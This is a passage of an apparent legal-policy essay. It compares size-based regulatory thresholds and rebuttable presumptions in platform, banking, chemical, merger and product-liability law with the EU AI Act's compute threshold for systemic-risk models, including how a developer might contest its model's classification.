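Amazon also argued that the legislature could have used "qualitative" criteria, or a presumption that companies could contest, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria and concluded that deciding case by case would be slower, more expensive and less certain. Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it disputed the delay and expense, which the judges thought were enough to justify the fixed threshold. The judges gave little weight to the argument about compliance costs, partly because neither party had estimated the cost of the necessary changes to its computer systems. They added that consumer protection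 can justify even significant losses for some companies.

The judges in the Amazon case asked only whether the legislature's choice was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate, because the legislature had to make political and economic choices. They said that Amazon could not have won just by showing that a less restrictive measure existed. A threshold can therefore pass this test and still be less fair than an available alternative. The judgment makes a legal challenge to the AI Act's compute threshold look difficult, but it doesn't show that the threshold is fair.

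Both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). Its six grounds include claims that the General Court wrongly presumed that users had seen merchants' content and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, 2026, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*). *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February 2026. The Court of Justice could still reach a different result in either case.

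### Banks: $50 billion, then $250 billion

Amazon argued that marketplaces cannot pose "systemic" risks because they do not form a system as banks do. Banks lend to one another, so the failure of one can bring down others. The General Court answered that the DSA is about risks to society as a whole, so it does not matter whether one marketplace's problems spread to others.

Banking law treats large institutions differently mainly because their losses can spread to others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 165 required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set stricter standards for every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards applied even to companies with a clean record or a simple business. These companies had to meet tougher rules on capital and ready cash,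 undergo stress tests that simulate a severe recession, and write a "living will" explaining how the authorities could wind them up in an orderly way. The Act's stated purpose was to protect the financial system from the distress or failure of large, interconnected institutions.

Regional banks objected that they mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans, so their failure would not endanger the country as the collapse of a Wall Street firm might. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, later agreed that the threshold was too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if their riskiness, complexity or other features made this appropriate. A whole category of banks therefore got relief without each having to prove that it was safe.

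In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets and Frank on its board, failed two days later. The government feared that the panic would spread, so it guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the usual insurance limit. A Federal Reserve review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's managers, supervisors who were slow to act, and the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law. The failures weaken the regional banks' argument about ordinary business, but they do not prove that $50 billion was the right threshold, since most banks between $50 billion and $250 billion survived.

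Congress treated other financial companies, such as insurers, differently. Dodd-Frank created a committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten American financial stability. The council must consider a list of factors in each case, including the company's debts, its links to other firms and its size. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, an insurer with about $900 billion in assets, and MetLife sued.

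In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation for three reasons. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would happen next. It had also predicted damage to other institutions without properly estimating their losses, and it had refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018.

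MetLife thus avoided designation, although it was eighteen times as large as the smallest banks that Dodd-Frank covered automatically. Collyer insisted on evidence about the individual company because she was reviewing an agency's decision. An agency has to follow its own guidance and explain its reasoning, whereas Congress may write a number into a statute without making findings about each bank. The ruling therefore gives critics of compute thresholds less support than it might seem to. The closer parallel in AI law would be if the European Commission designated a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because of its particular features.

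### Hazardous chemicals: tonnes on site

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU's current law on such accidents, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, sets two quantity thresholds for each substance or class of substances. For chlorine, a toxic gas that waterworks use as a disinfectant, the thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes.

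A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities, adopt a written policy for preventing major accidents and take all necessary measures to prevent them. At 25 tonnes it must also submit a detailed safety report and prepare an emergency plan. The operator must be able to prove to the authorities at any time that it has taken the necessary measures. Chemical companies therefore already bear the kind of burden of proof that critics of SB 1047 called unprecedented for software. However, they have to prove that they took precautions, not that an accident is impossible.

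The American counterpart is the Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency runs under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Its threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, or about 1.1 tonnes, in a single process. An operator above the threshold must work out how far the gas would travel in a worst-case release, record past accidents, prepare for emergencies and file a plan with the agency. Most operators must also have an accident-prevention programme that includes training and maintenance.

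A waterworks that connects two standard one-ton cylinders, which together hold 4,000 pounds of chlorine, exceeds the American threshold but has less than a fifth of the amount needed to reach the European one. Chlorine is equally poisonous in both places, and the difference reflects how many small sites each legislature was willing to regulate. Setting a threshold can therefore involve considerable choice even where the science is well understood.

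The Seveso III Directive does not exempt an individual site that shows its hazard is low. A national government can tell the Commission that a substance could not in practice cause a major accident, given its physical form, properties and concentration. If the Commission agrees, it must propose legislation to remove the substance from the directive. Removal would benefit everyone who stores the substance, and a company could not obtain it by showing only that it handles chlorine unusually well.

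The American programme is more flexible. A process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest set of duties, if a worst-case release would not reach places where the public might be exposed, no release in the previous five years caused certain kinds of harm off the site, and the operator has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. The operator still has to calculate the worst case and file a plan, but it avoids most of the prevention programme. Some rules also let the operator disregard a chemical in a mixture if it can show that the mixture will not readily evaporate or burn. Every operator above the threshold must therefore investigate the danger, but those that find it to be low have fewer duties.

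### What the numbers measure

The four kinds of threshold look alike in a statute but relate to harm differently. If a tank holds 5 tonnes of chlorine instead of the recorded 10, the largest possible leak is half as big as regulators thought. If a platform has 30 million users instead of 60 million, a dangerous listing can reach half as many people. If a bank owes half as much as regulators thought, its creditors can lose at most half as much. But if a company trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations instead of the recorded 10^26, correcting the figure does not change how dangerous the model is, because its weights are the same.

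Training compute is therefore only evidence of danger, whereas the other measures track part of what would cause the harm. If a series of tests shows that a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, its training compute becomes nearly irrelevant to that danger. An inspection may show that a tank holding 10 tonnes of chlorine is sound and far from the nearest house, but the quantity still matters because it affects how much harm a leak could do.

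| Field | Measure and threshold | Connection to harm | Relief for a company that poses little danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (EU) | 10 tonnes of chlorine, more duties at 25 | Quantity limits how large a release can be | None for a single site; legislation can remove a substance |
| Chemicals (US) | 2,500 pounds of chlorine | Same | Lighter duties if a worst-case release would not reach the public and other conditions hold |
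| Platforms (EU) | 45 million monthly users | Users are the people whom harmful content can reach | No exemption; fewer risks to mitigate |
| Banks (US) | $250 billion in assets, $50 billion before 2018 | Assets roughly indicate how much others could lose | No exemption above the threshold; case-by-case decisions from $100 billion |
| AI models (EU) | 10^25 FLOP | Compute predicts capability | The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
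| AI models (California, New York, Illinois) | 10^26 operations | Same | None |

Chemical thresholds are the worst comparison for defenders of compute thresholds to rely on, because chemical quantities have the most direct connection to harm and the thresholds also reflect how dangerous each substance is. The lower European threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine, 50 for ammonia and 2,500 for petrol. A compute threshold usually counts an operation spent on learning poetry the same as one spent on learning virology. President Biden's executive order was an exception, because it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

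User numbers look like a closer match, since the DSA and the AI Act both use the phrase "systemic risk" and the AI Act's definition mentions a model's reach. The Amazon judgment also suggests that a developer would fail if it argued that its model is not part of an interconnected system. But training compute does not measure reach, since a company can train a huge model and never release it, and a small model can have a hundred million users. If reach were the concern, the obvious method would be to count users, and the AI Act already lets the Commission consider user numbers when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold.

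Of the three measures, bank assets are the closest to training scale. A bank's size limits how much its creditors can lose, but the danger to everyone else also depends on who those creditors are, how quickly they can withdraw their money and whether other institutions hold similar assets. Regulators are concerned with a rare event they cannot observe in advance, so they use size, which they can look up. The remedies are also similar. A stress test checks how a bank would behave in a crisis, much as an evaluation checks what a model would do if a criminal used it.

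Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, defends a similar comparison between banks and platforms. In both fields, regulators assess risks in advance, give heavier duties to the most important companies and act under uncertainty. He thinks the Amazon judgment rejected only the idea that systemic risk must spread from one company to another. He is defending his own earlier paper, but his reading fits the judgment's passage about marketplaces. The similarities he lists apply at least as well to AI developers.

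Banking regulation gives only qualified support to compute thresholds. International regulators use a score to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, because they did not consider size sufficient. The score gives one fifth of the weight each to a bank's size, its connections to other institutions, its complexity, its cross-border activity and how hard it would be to replace. Sara Hooker's proposed index for AI models would similarly combine compute with other measures.

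In both banking and AI, an indirect measure of risk justifies tests more easily than costly safeguards. A legislature that relies on an indirect measure also owes companies more effort to correct its errors, by moving the threshold, adding other indicators or reducing duties for companies whose test results are reassuring. By that standard, California's light duties for smaller frontier developers are easy to defend. A law that required strict, costly security for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of test results, would need better evidence of risk than the amount of compute used.

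Legislators wrote the chemical rules after the Seveso disaster and the banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when they could study what had gone wrong. Legislators setting a compute threshold have no AI catastrophe to learn from, so their choice is more speculative. This strengthens a developer's claim that the legislature should revisit the threshold often.

### Sharp lines

A numerical threshold gives a company notice of its duties, the kind of fair warning that Hart thought criminal law should give. A bank can tell from its accounts when it is nearing $250 billion in assets, and does not have to guess what an official will consider "large" or "risky". Notice is also useful for duties outside criminal law, since a company cannot budget for an audit it does not know it will need.

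Sharp lines also limit officials' discretion. A regulator that can choose whom to supervise may favour companies with good lobbyists, punish its critics or avoid a difficult opponent. It will also take longer to decide. Amazon published its user figure on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated its store 67 days later. The American council examined MetLife closely for about 17 months before designating it, and the judge cancelled the designation about 15 months later. A model that takes 17 months to classify may be obsolete before its developer has any duties.

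Size thresholds provide speed and notice, but they impose different duties on similar companies near the line. A bank with $251 billion in assets is not importantly different from one with $249 billion, nor is a training run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 9.9 × 10^24. But individual decisions can also separate similar companies. The council designated Prudential, a giant life insurer like MetLife, in 2013 and did not release it until October 2018, more than two years after MetLife had won in court. Replacing a compute threshold with case-by-case decisions would therefore not necessarily remove arbitrary differences between developers.

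Companies also change their behaviour to stay below legal thresholds. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under the $50 billion threshold for several years before Congress raised it. Whether this defeats a law's purpose depends on what the threshold measures. A factory that stores less chlorine to stay below 10 tonnes reduces the damage one leak can do, though it may need more deliveries. An AI developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP by using a more efficient training method or distilling a larger model may still produce a model as capable as the one it would otherwise have trained, which would leave the public no safer.

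Legislatures can reduce the difference in duties on either side of a threshold by adding duties in steps. A site that goes from 9 to 11 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and write a prevention policy, but it does not need the full safety report until it reaches 25. The American AI statutes also have a second step, but it depends on a company's revenue, which makes the cost easier to bear but does not help identify dangerous models. The AI Act adds its four extra duties all at once. If it required only notification and a basic evaluation at 10^25 FLOP, and the remaining duties at a higher figure, a developer just over the first threshold would have a much weaker complaint, and officials would need no additional discretion.

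## What happens when firms try to rebut presumptions based on size?

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets companies contest their classification, as Amazon wanted the Digital Services Act to do, and companies have done so since 2023. By late 2026 the European Commission had accepted their arguments for at least twelve services. It had rejected ByteDance's arguments for TikTok, and ByteDance has taken that decision to the EU's highest court. The usefulness of such a right depends on the rules of proof, which vary considerably among laws with a "rebuttable presumption".

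### Who loses if the evidence is balanced?

Lawyers distinguish between two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or regulator is still undecided after hearing all the evidence. A presumption can shift the burden of production alone, or both burdens.

The presumption of death after seven years' absence illustrates the difference between shifting the burden of production and shifting the burden of persuasion. Suppose a woman claims on her missing husband's life insurance, and the insurer produces a witness who thinks he saw the man in Lisbon last year. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the insurer has now met it, and the wife must persuade the court that her husband is dead, although his long absence still counts as evidence. If the presumption also shifted the burden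 of persuasion, the insurer must persuade the court that he is alive. If the court thinks he is as likely to be alive as dead, the wife loses under the first rule and wins under the second. In civil cases in American federal courts, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

The standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker has to be, matters just as much. In the earlier invented example, 10 of the 40 models above a compute threshold were dangerous. If developers could escape their duties by showing that a model was more likely harmless than not, the developers of all 40 could do so without any testing, by pointing out that three quarters of such models are harmless. The evaluations in that example cleared 27 harmless models and 1 dangerous one, so a cleared model would be about 96 percent likely to be harmless.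 That would be enough if the law required 95 percent certainty, but if it required 99 percent, no developer could rebut the presumption with those evaluations.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is meant to keep digital markets open to competition. It places duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, combine people's personal data from different services without their consent, or stop merchants from offering different prices elsewhere. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, each of which the DMA presumes from numbers:

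- The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The DMA presumes this if it had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or was worth at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- It provides a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers. The DMA presumes this if the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
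- It has an entrenched and durable position, or foreseeably soon will. The DMA presumes this if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

Under the DMA, a company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. Article 3(5) lets the company argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements. The Commission may immediately reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments meet that standard, it may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. Even after an investigation, the company must have demonstrated that its service falls short of a requirement, so it becomes a gatekeeper if the evidence is evenly balanced. The AI Act's rebuttal rule has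 similar wording, so companies' experience with the DMA is relevant to AI developers.

### Why ByteDance lost

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the required number, and ByteDance was worth well over the €75 billion threshold. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, received ByteDance's reply a week later and designated the company on 5 September, without opening a market investigation. ByteDance sued and lost in the General Court in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

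The judges first had to decide how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation. The judges disagreed because the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question, though it does not have to disprove them conclusively at this stage. To keep the presumptions rebuttable, the judges also ruled that the Commission could not dismiss an argument merely because ByteDance had not expressed it in figures, as long as the argument related directly to one of the three presumptions.

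ByteDance argued that its impact in Europe was limited because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and its high market value came mostly from China. The judges held that the Commission had made a legal error in calling the turnover irrelevant. But turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, so a low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, and ByteDance's other arguments on this point failed. The company could use money from China to expand in Europe, and TikTok's rapid growth there suggested that the cultural and regulatory barriers it complained of had not held it back much.

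ByteDance then argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because, unlike Meta and Alphabet, ByteDance had no "ecosystem", a group of connected services that makes it harder for customers to leave. The General Court found that ByteDance had asserted this without explaining how its services were related, although it was in the best position to do so. The judges accepted that the law cannot require a company to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but asking ByteDance to describe its own products did not go that far. Even without an ecosystem like Meta's, TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

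ByteDance also pointed out that many TikTok users had accounts on other social networks. Its own figures showed that this was normal, since more than 65 percent of the users of each network it listed also used two others. If such evidence were enough, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers them. The figures also didn't show how much time people spent on each network. A rebuttal has to explain what is unusual about the company's own case, because an argument that would also exempt all its competitors is an objection to the law itself.

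The last of the three presumptions was that ByteDance held an entrenched position. ByteDance described itself as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, but the judges thought a challenger could become a gatekeeper, as TikTok's growth showed. They refused to consider a chart of rival services that had imitated TikTok, because ByteDance had not submitted it to the Commission. They added that the chart proved little, since it gave only the year each imitation appeared.

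ByteDance's remaining arguments came closest to a complaint about fairness. It said that the cost of compliance would hold back a challenger, and that the Commission had read Article 3(5) too narrowly for the provision to weed out "false positives", meaning companies that meet the thresholds but are not gatekeepers. The judges agreed that the Commission could disregard these arguments because they did not address any particular presumption. A company that thinks the burden is unfair even if the presumption is true must therefore challenge the law itself, as Amazon did with the Digital Services Act.

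The evidence ByteDance submitted makes its defeat hard to criticise, but the procedure is less easy to defend. Besides making a legal error about turnover, the Commission infringed ByteDance's right to be heard by not telling it beforehand that it believed ByteDance did have an ecosystem. A company that must make its whole case at the start needs to know what the regulator thinks it has to answer. Neither mistake affected the outcome, because the judges thought the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

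In May 2026 the Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal, the Court's first hearing on the interpretation of the DMA according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*. The company argued that it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). ByteDance has a point that the standard is unclear, because it is difficult to say what a highly plausible doubt is and how far it falls short of disproof. Its lawyers also warned that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News. The Commission answered that it had to be able to act before such a company became untouchable.

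On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to rule against ByteDance. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and would probably rule in the coming months.

### Twelve services that escaped

Unlike ByteDance, some companies have successfully rebutted the presumption, usually without going to court. Article 3(5) mentions only rejecting a company's arguments or investigating them, but the Commission has also accepted some immediately. Successful rebuttals up to late 2026 include the following:

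| Services | Company | Notification | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail; Outlook.com; Samsung's browser | Alphabet; Microsoft; Samsung | July 2023 | September 2023, at once | About 9 weeks |
| X Ads; TikTok Ads | X; ByteDance | March 2024 | May 2024, at once | About 10 weeks |
| Apple Ads; Apple Maps | Apple | November 2025 | February 2026, at once | 10 weeks |
| iMessage; Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Apple; Microsoft | July 2023 | February 2024, after an investigation | About 7 months |
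| X (the social network) | X | March 2024 | October 2024, after an investigation | About 7½ months |

The Commission accepted seven rebuttals at once and five after an investigation lasting about five months, usually because the service was not an important gateway even though it had enough users to create the presumption. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) lists among the reasons the relatively low usage of Apple Maps in the EU and the very limited scale of Apple Ads in online advertising. ByteDance had also argued that TikTok was smaller than its rivals, but TikTok was half the size of Facebook, which is not small. The thresholds count absolute numbers of users, so they catch some services that are minor in a huge market. Rebuttal has worked well at correcting that particular error.

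The twelve successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, because many companies did not contest their designations. The Commission designated 22 services in September 2023 alone. All five investigations ended in the company's favour, which suggests that the Commission opened them only when the company already had a strong case. The decision made in the first 45 working days is therefore the one that matters for most companies.

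Most of the successes also gave only partial relief. Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and ByteDance remained gatekeepers because of their other services, and only Samsung and X avoided the status altogether. Persuading judges has been harder than persuading the Commission. Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status* reported that Apple lost its cases over the App Store and the iOS operating system, nearly three years after the Commission designated them. A successful rebuttal can also be challenged in court, as happened when Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued the Commission over its decision to spare Edge.

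### Mergers: the government still has to persuade

American merger law uses a presumption that is easier to rebut. Under the Clayton Act, courts can stop a merger that may substantially lessen competition. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30 percent of the local market. The Supreme Court held that a merger that creates a company with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration is so likely to harm competition that courts must block it, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that such harm is unlikely. This meant the government no longer had to predict in detail how each merger would affect prices.

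In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington weakened this presumption. Tampella, a Finnish company that made rigs for drilling hard rock underground, wanted to buy a Baker Hughes subsidiary that made the same kind of rig. Together the two businesses made about three quarters of American sales in 1988. The companies answered that a single contract could transform the market shares because so few rigs were sold each year, that buyers were sophisticated and compared offers carefully, and that new competitors could enter. The government wanted the court to require the companies to show clearly that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively.

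The court refused, in an opinion by Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court the following year. It set out a procedure in three steps:

1. The government creates the presumption by showing a high market share and concentration.
2. The companies produce evidence that these figures give a misleading picture of the merger's effects. The stronger the government's case, the more evidence they need.
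3. The government must then produce further evidence of harm, and it has the burden of persuasion throughout.

If the evidence is balanced at the end, the merger goes ahead. The court ruled for Baker Hughes and Tampella. It thought that requiring a clear showing from the companies would come close to making them prove that their merger didn't threaten competition, when the statute puts the burden of proof on the government.

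ByteDance might still have lost under this procedure, because TikTok's size and growth were good evidence for the Commission. But the Commission would have had to prove that businesses depended on TikTok, rather than point to gaps in ByteDance's account. The General Court repeatedly noted how far TikTok exceeded the thresholds, which suggests that a company just above them could succeed with a weaker rebuttal, as it could under this procedure.

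The companies in *Baker Hughes* also showed that market concentration was a poor guide to harm in their own market, because a few sales could change it so much. ByteDance had difficulty making that kind of rebuttal. A company can make one only if the decision-maker will consider why the presumption normally holds and whether those reasons apply to that company.

### Defective products: presumptions after harm

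The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 contains presumptions that depend on an injury rather than on size. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. An injured person normally has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not negligence. This is difficult when the product is complicated, because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence about it.

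Suppose a diabetic becomes seriously ill after an AI system recommends the wrong dose of insulin. If the patient's evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

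Disclosure may not be enough, because even an expert may be unable to tell from thousands of pages of records why the system recommended that dose. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that a nurse entered the wrong weight. Evidence that its engineers were careful would not be enough, since the directive does not require fault. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with a presumption to help victims who sued for negligence, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

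The injured patient still has to bring evidence about this product, and only someone who has suffered damage can use the presumptions. This makes the reversal of the burden of proof narrower and more defensible than under a threshold. A manufacturer whose product never hurts anyone has nothing to rebut, however large the company or its training runs. The directive also gives the patient access to the manufacturer's records before it allows a presumption on grounds of difficulty, so that the presumption fills a gap that disclosure could not.

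The DMA relies on a similar idea, because ByteDance knew its own services better than the Commission did. But a company's rivals have some of the evidence it needs. ByteDance could describe how people used TikTok, but Meta had the best figures on how much time those people spent on Instagram. A fair procedure would not expect a company to produce data that only its competitors have, and companies can cite the judges' remark about unrealistic steps to argue this.

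### Delay, cost and duties in the meantime

Apple and Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising while the Commission was investigating those services. If the services had turned out to be important gateways, the delay would have harmed the businesses and users that the DMA protects. After designation, the burden of delay falls on the company, which must comply while it challenges the decision. ByteDance had six months to comply, and in February 2024 the General Court refused to suspend the decision while the case continued. The deadline passed in March, and the judgment came in July, even though the judges had agreed to hear the case quickly. In BusinessLIVE's *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label* (2024), a TikTok spokesperson said that the company had already taken measures to comply before the deadline. Winning the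 appeal would free ByteDance from future duties, but it would not recover the engineering time already spent on compliance.

Delay can hurt merging companies, because they often have to wait for the court before they can combine. Financing may expire and employees may leave while they wait, so the companies may abandon a harmless merger that the court would have approved. A manufacturer sued under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, can usually keep selling its product and pays no damages until it loses, though it still has to pay lawyers and disclose documents.

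The process isn't quick without a presumption either. The Commission can designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, but it then has to establish the three requirements itself. It began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on this basis in November 2025. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November 2026 that the Commission was set to designate both but had yet to make a final decision. By then the process had taken more than a year, compared with about ten weeks for Apple Maps.

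Companies that succeeded under the DMA, such as Alphabet, Apple and Samsung, can easily afford specialist lawyers and economists. Since the thresholds apply only to very large companies, their record cannot show whether a start-up could rebut a presumption as well. Leaving aside the value of its reputation, a company gains from contesting a presumption only if

q × D > R

A company gains from contesting a presumption only if the cost of the duties it would avoid, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds the cost of preparing its case. Suppose the duties cost $5 million and a rebuttal costs $2 million. The company should contest the presumption only if its chance of success is above 40 percent, so a standard of proof that reduces the chance to 30 percent will discourage it even if its product is harmless. If the company has to spend $3 million of the $5 million before it gets a decision,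 it can save at most $2 million, so it would gain nothing by contesting the presumption even if it were certain to win.

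## Does the right to rebut in the AI Act answer the fairness objection?

A developer that wants to contest its model's classification under the EU's AI Act usually has to do so before it has a finished model to test. Article 52(2), in the European Commission's online edition, lets the developer present its arguments "with its notification", which is due within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. A developer that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must therefore base its arguments on its plans for the model.

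The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on its guidelines, so they are the best available indication of what a rebuttal involves. But they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How a provider contests the classification

The provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them cannot present it. Alternatively, the provider can concede that the model is among the most advanced and argue that its "specific characteristics" make it safe anyway. Under the guidelines, however, the provider cannot use this second argument to win an exemption based on safeguards it has installed or plans to install.

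Developers of some large models don't need to rebut the presumption, because the duties cover only general-purpose models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It falls outside the rules because its abilities are narrow, and so should a weather model trained with a hundred times as much compute.

A provider that denies having a high-impact model has "the burden of adducing evidence". It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add any other information relevant to the model's abilities, such as its size, training data and methods, and the tools it will use. The provider can forecast results with a scaling analysis, which involves training several much smaller models, plotting their scores against training compute and extending the curve. Its arguments must "manifestly" call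 the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission must give reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. In its case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), ByteDance learned one of the Commission's reasons too late to answer it, so a draft like this would have helped.

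Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Further training that made the model much more capable might be such a change.

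Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, whereas the DMA gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company or open an investigation. Article 52 also does not expressly allow a second attempt. Article 52(5) lets a provider with new and detailed reasons request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission used its separate power to designate the model. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose forecast failed to convince the Commission has no such right, even if the finished model performs badly or newer models soon overtake it. The provider could ask the EU courts to annul the rejection, but they would mainly consider whether the Commission had decided correctly on the evidence it had at the time.

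The Act also leaves unclear who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A burden of adducing evidence sounds like a burden of production, which the provider could meet with credible test results. But Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. That sounds like a burden of persuasion, so the provider would probably lose if the evidence were balanced.

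The word "manifestly" adds to the uncertainty. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls a presumption into question may get an investigation, in which it must prove its case. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so a developer could reasonably argue that manifest doubt is enough to rebut the presumption. The Court of Justice's ruling on ByteDance's appeal may clarify how much doubt counts as manifest.

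The Commission does not appear to have published any decision on a rebuttal under the AI Act. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its reasons for accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments. A provider preparing a rebuttal may therefore have no precedents to study.

### A model far behind the leaders

Suppose a company plans in late 2026 to train a general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 percent above the threshold but about one-fortieth of the largest published estimate. By the earlier rough calculation, the model would be about a year and a half behind the leaders.

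The company trains a few small models and predicts that the full-sized one will score about 50 percent on a set of difficult tests, where the leading models score between 80 and 90 percent. The company also explains that it is using standard training methods, so nobody should expect the model to do much better than is typical for its compute.

This should be a strong rebuttal. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve, so the model can be far better than anything that existed when legislators chose the threshold in 2023 and still not be among the most advanced. It should also help that the model only slightly exceeds the threshold.

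The company could still lose if the model had one outstanding ability. A model trained heavily on biology might be mediocre at law and mathematics but as good as any at designing proteins, and an average score would hide this. The company should therefore report its results by subject, and the Commission should be suspicious if it doesn't.

The word "exceptionally" could cause more trouble for developers. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. If 60 models exceeded it and only 15 were among the most advanced, the developers of the other 45 could all make the same argument. The General Court was not persuaded by evidence from ByteDance that would also have exempted most of its competitors, and the Commission might reject the 45 rebuttals for a similar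 reason.

That would be a mistake, because the definition of high-impact capabilities is comparative. A model well behind the leaders does not meet it, no matter how many other models are also behind. Accepting all 45 rebuttals would fit the definition better, but three quarters of the models above the threshold would then be exceptions, and raising the threshold would be simpler.

A successful rebuttal would not show that the model was harmless, since the leading models of early 2025 may also have been dangerous. The company would have disproved only the presumption about the model's capabilities, but that was what the law had presumed.

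### A careful developer at the frontier

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and takes excellent precautions. The model refuses dangerous requests, the company watches for suspicious customers, and outside experts have failed to breach its security. The company asks the Commission for an exemption.

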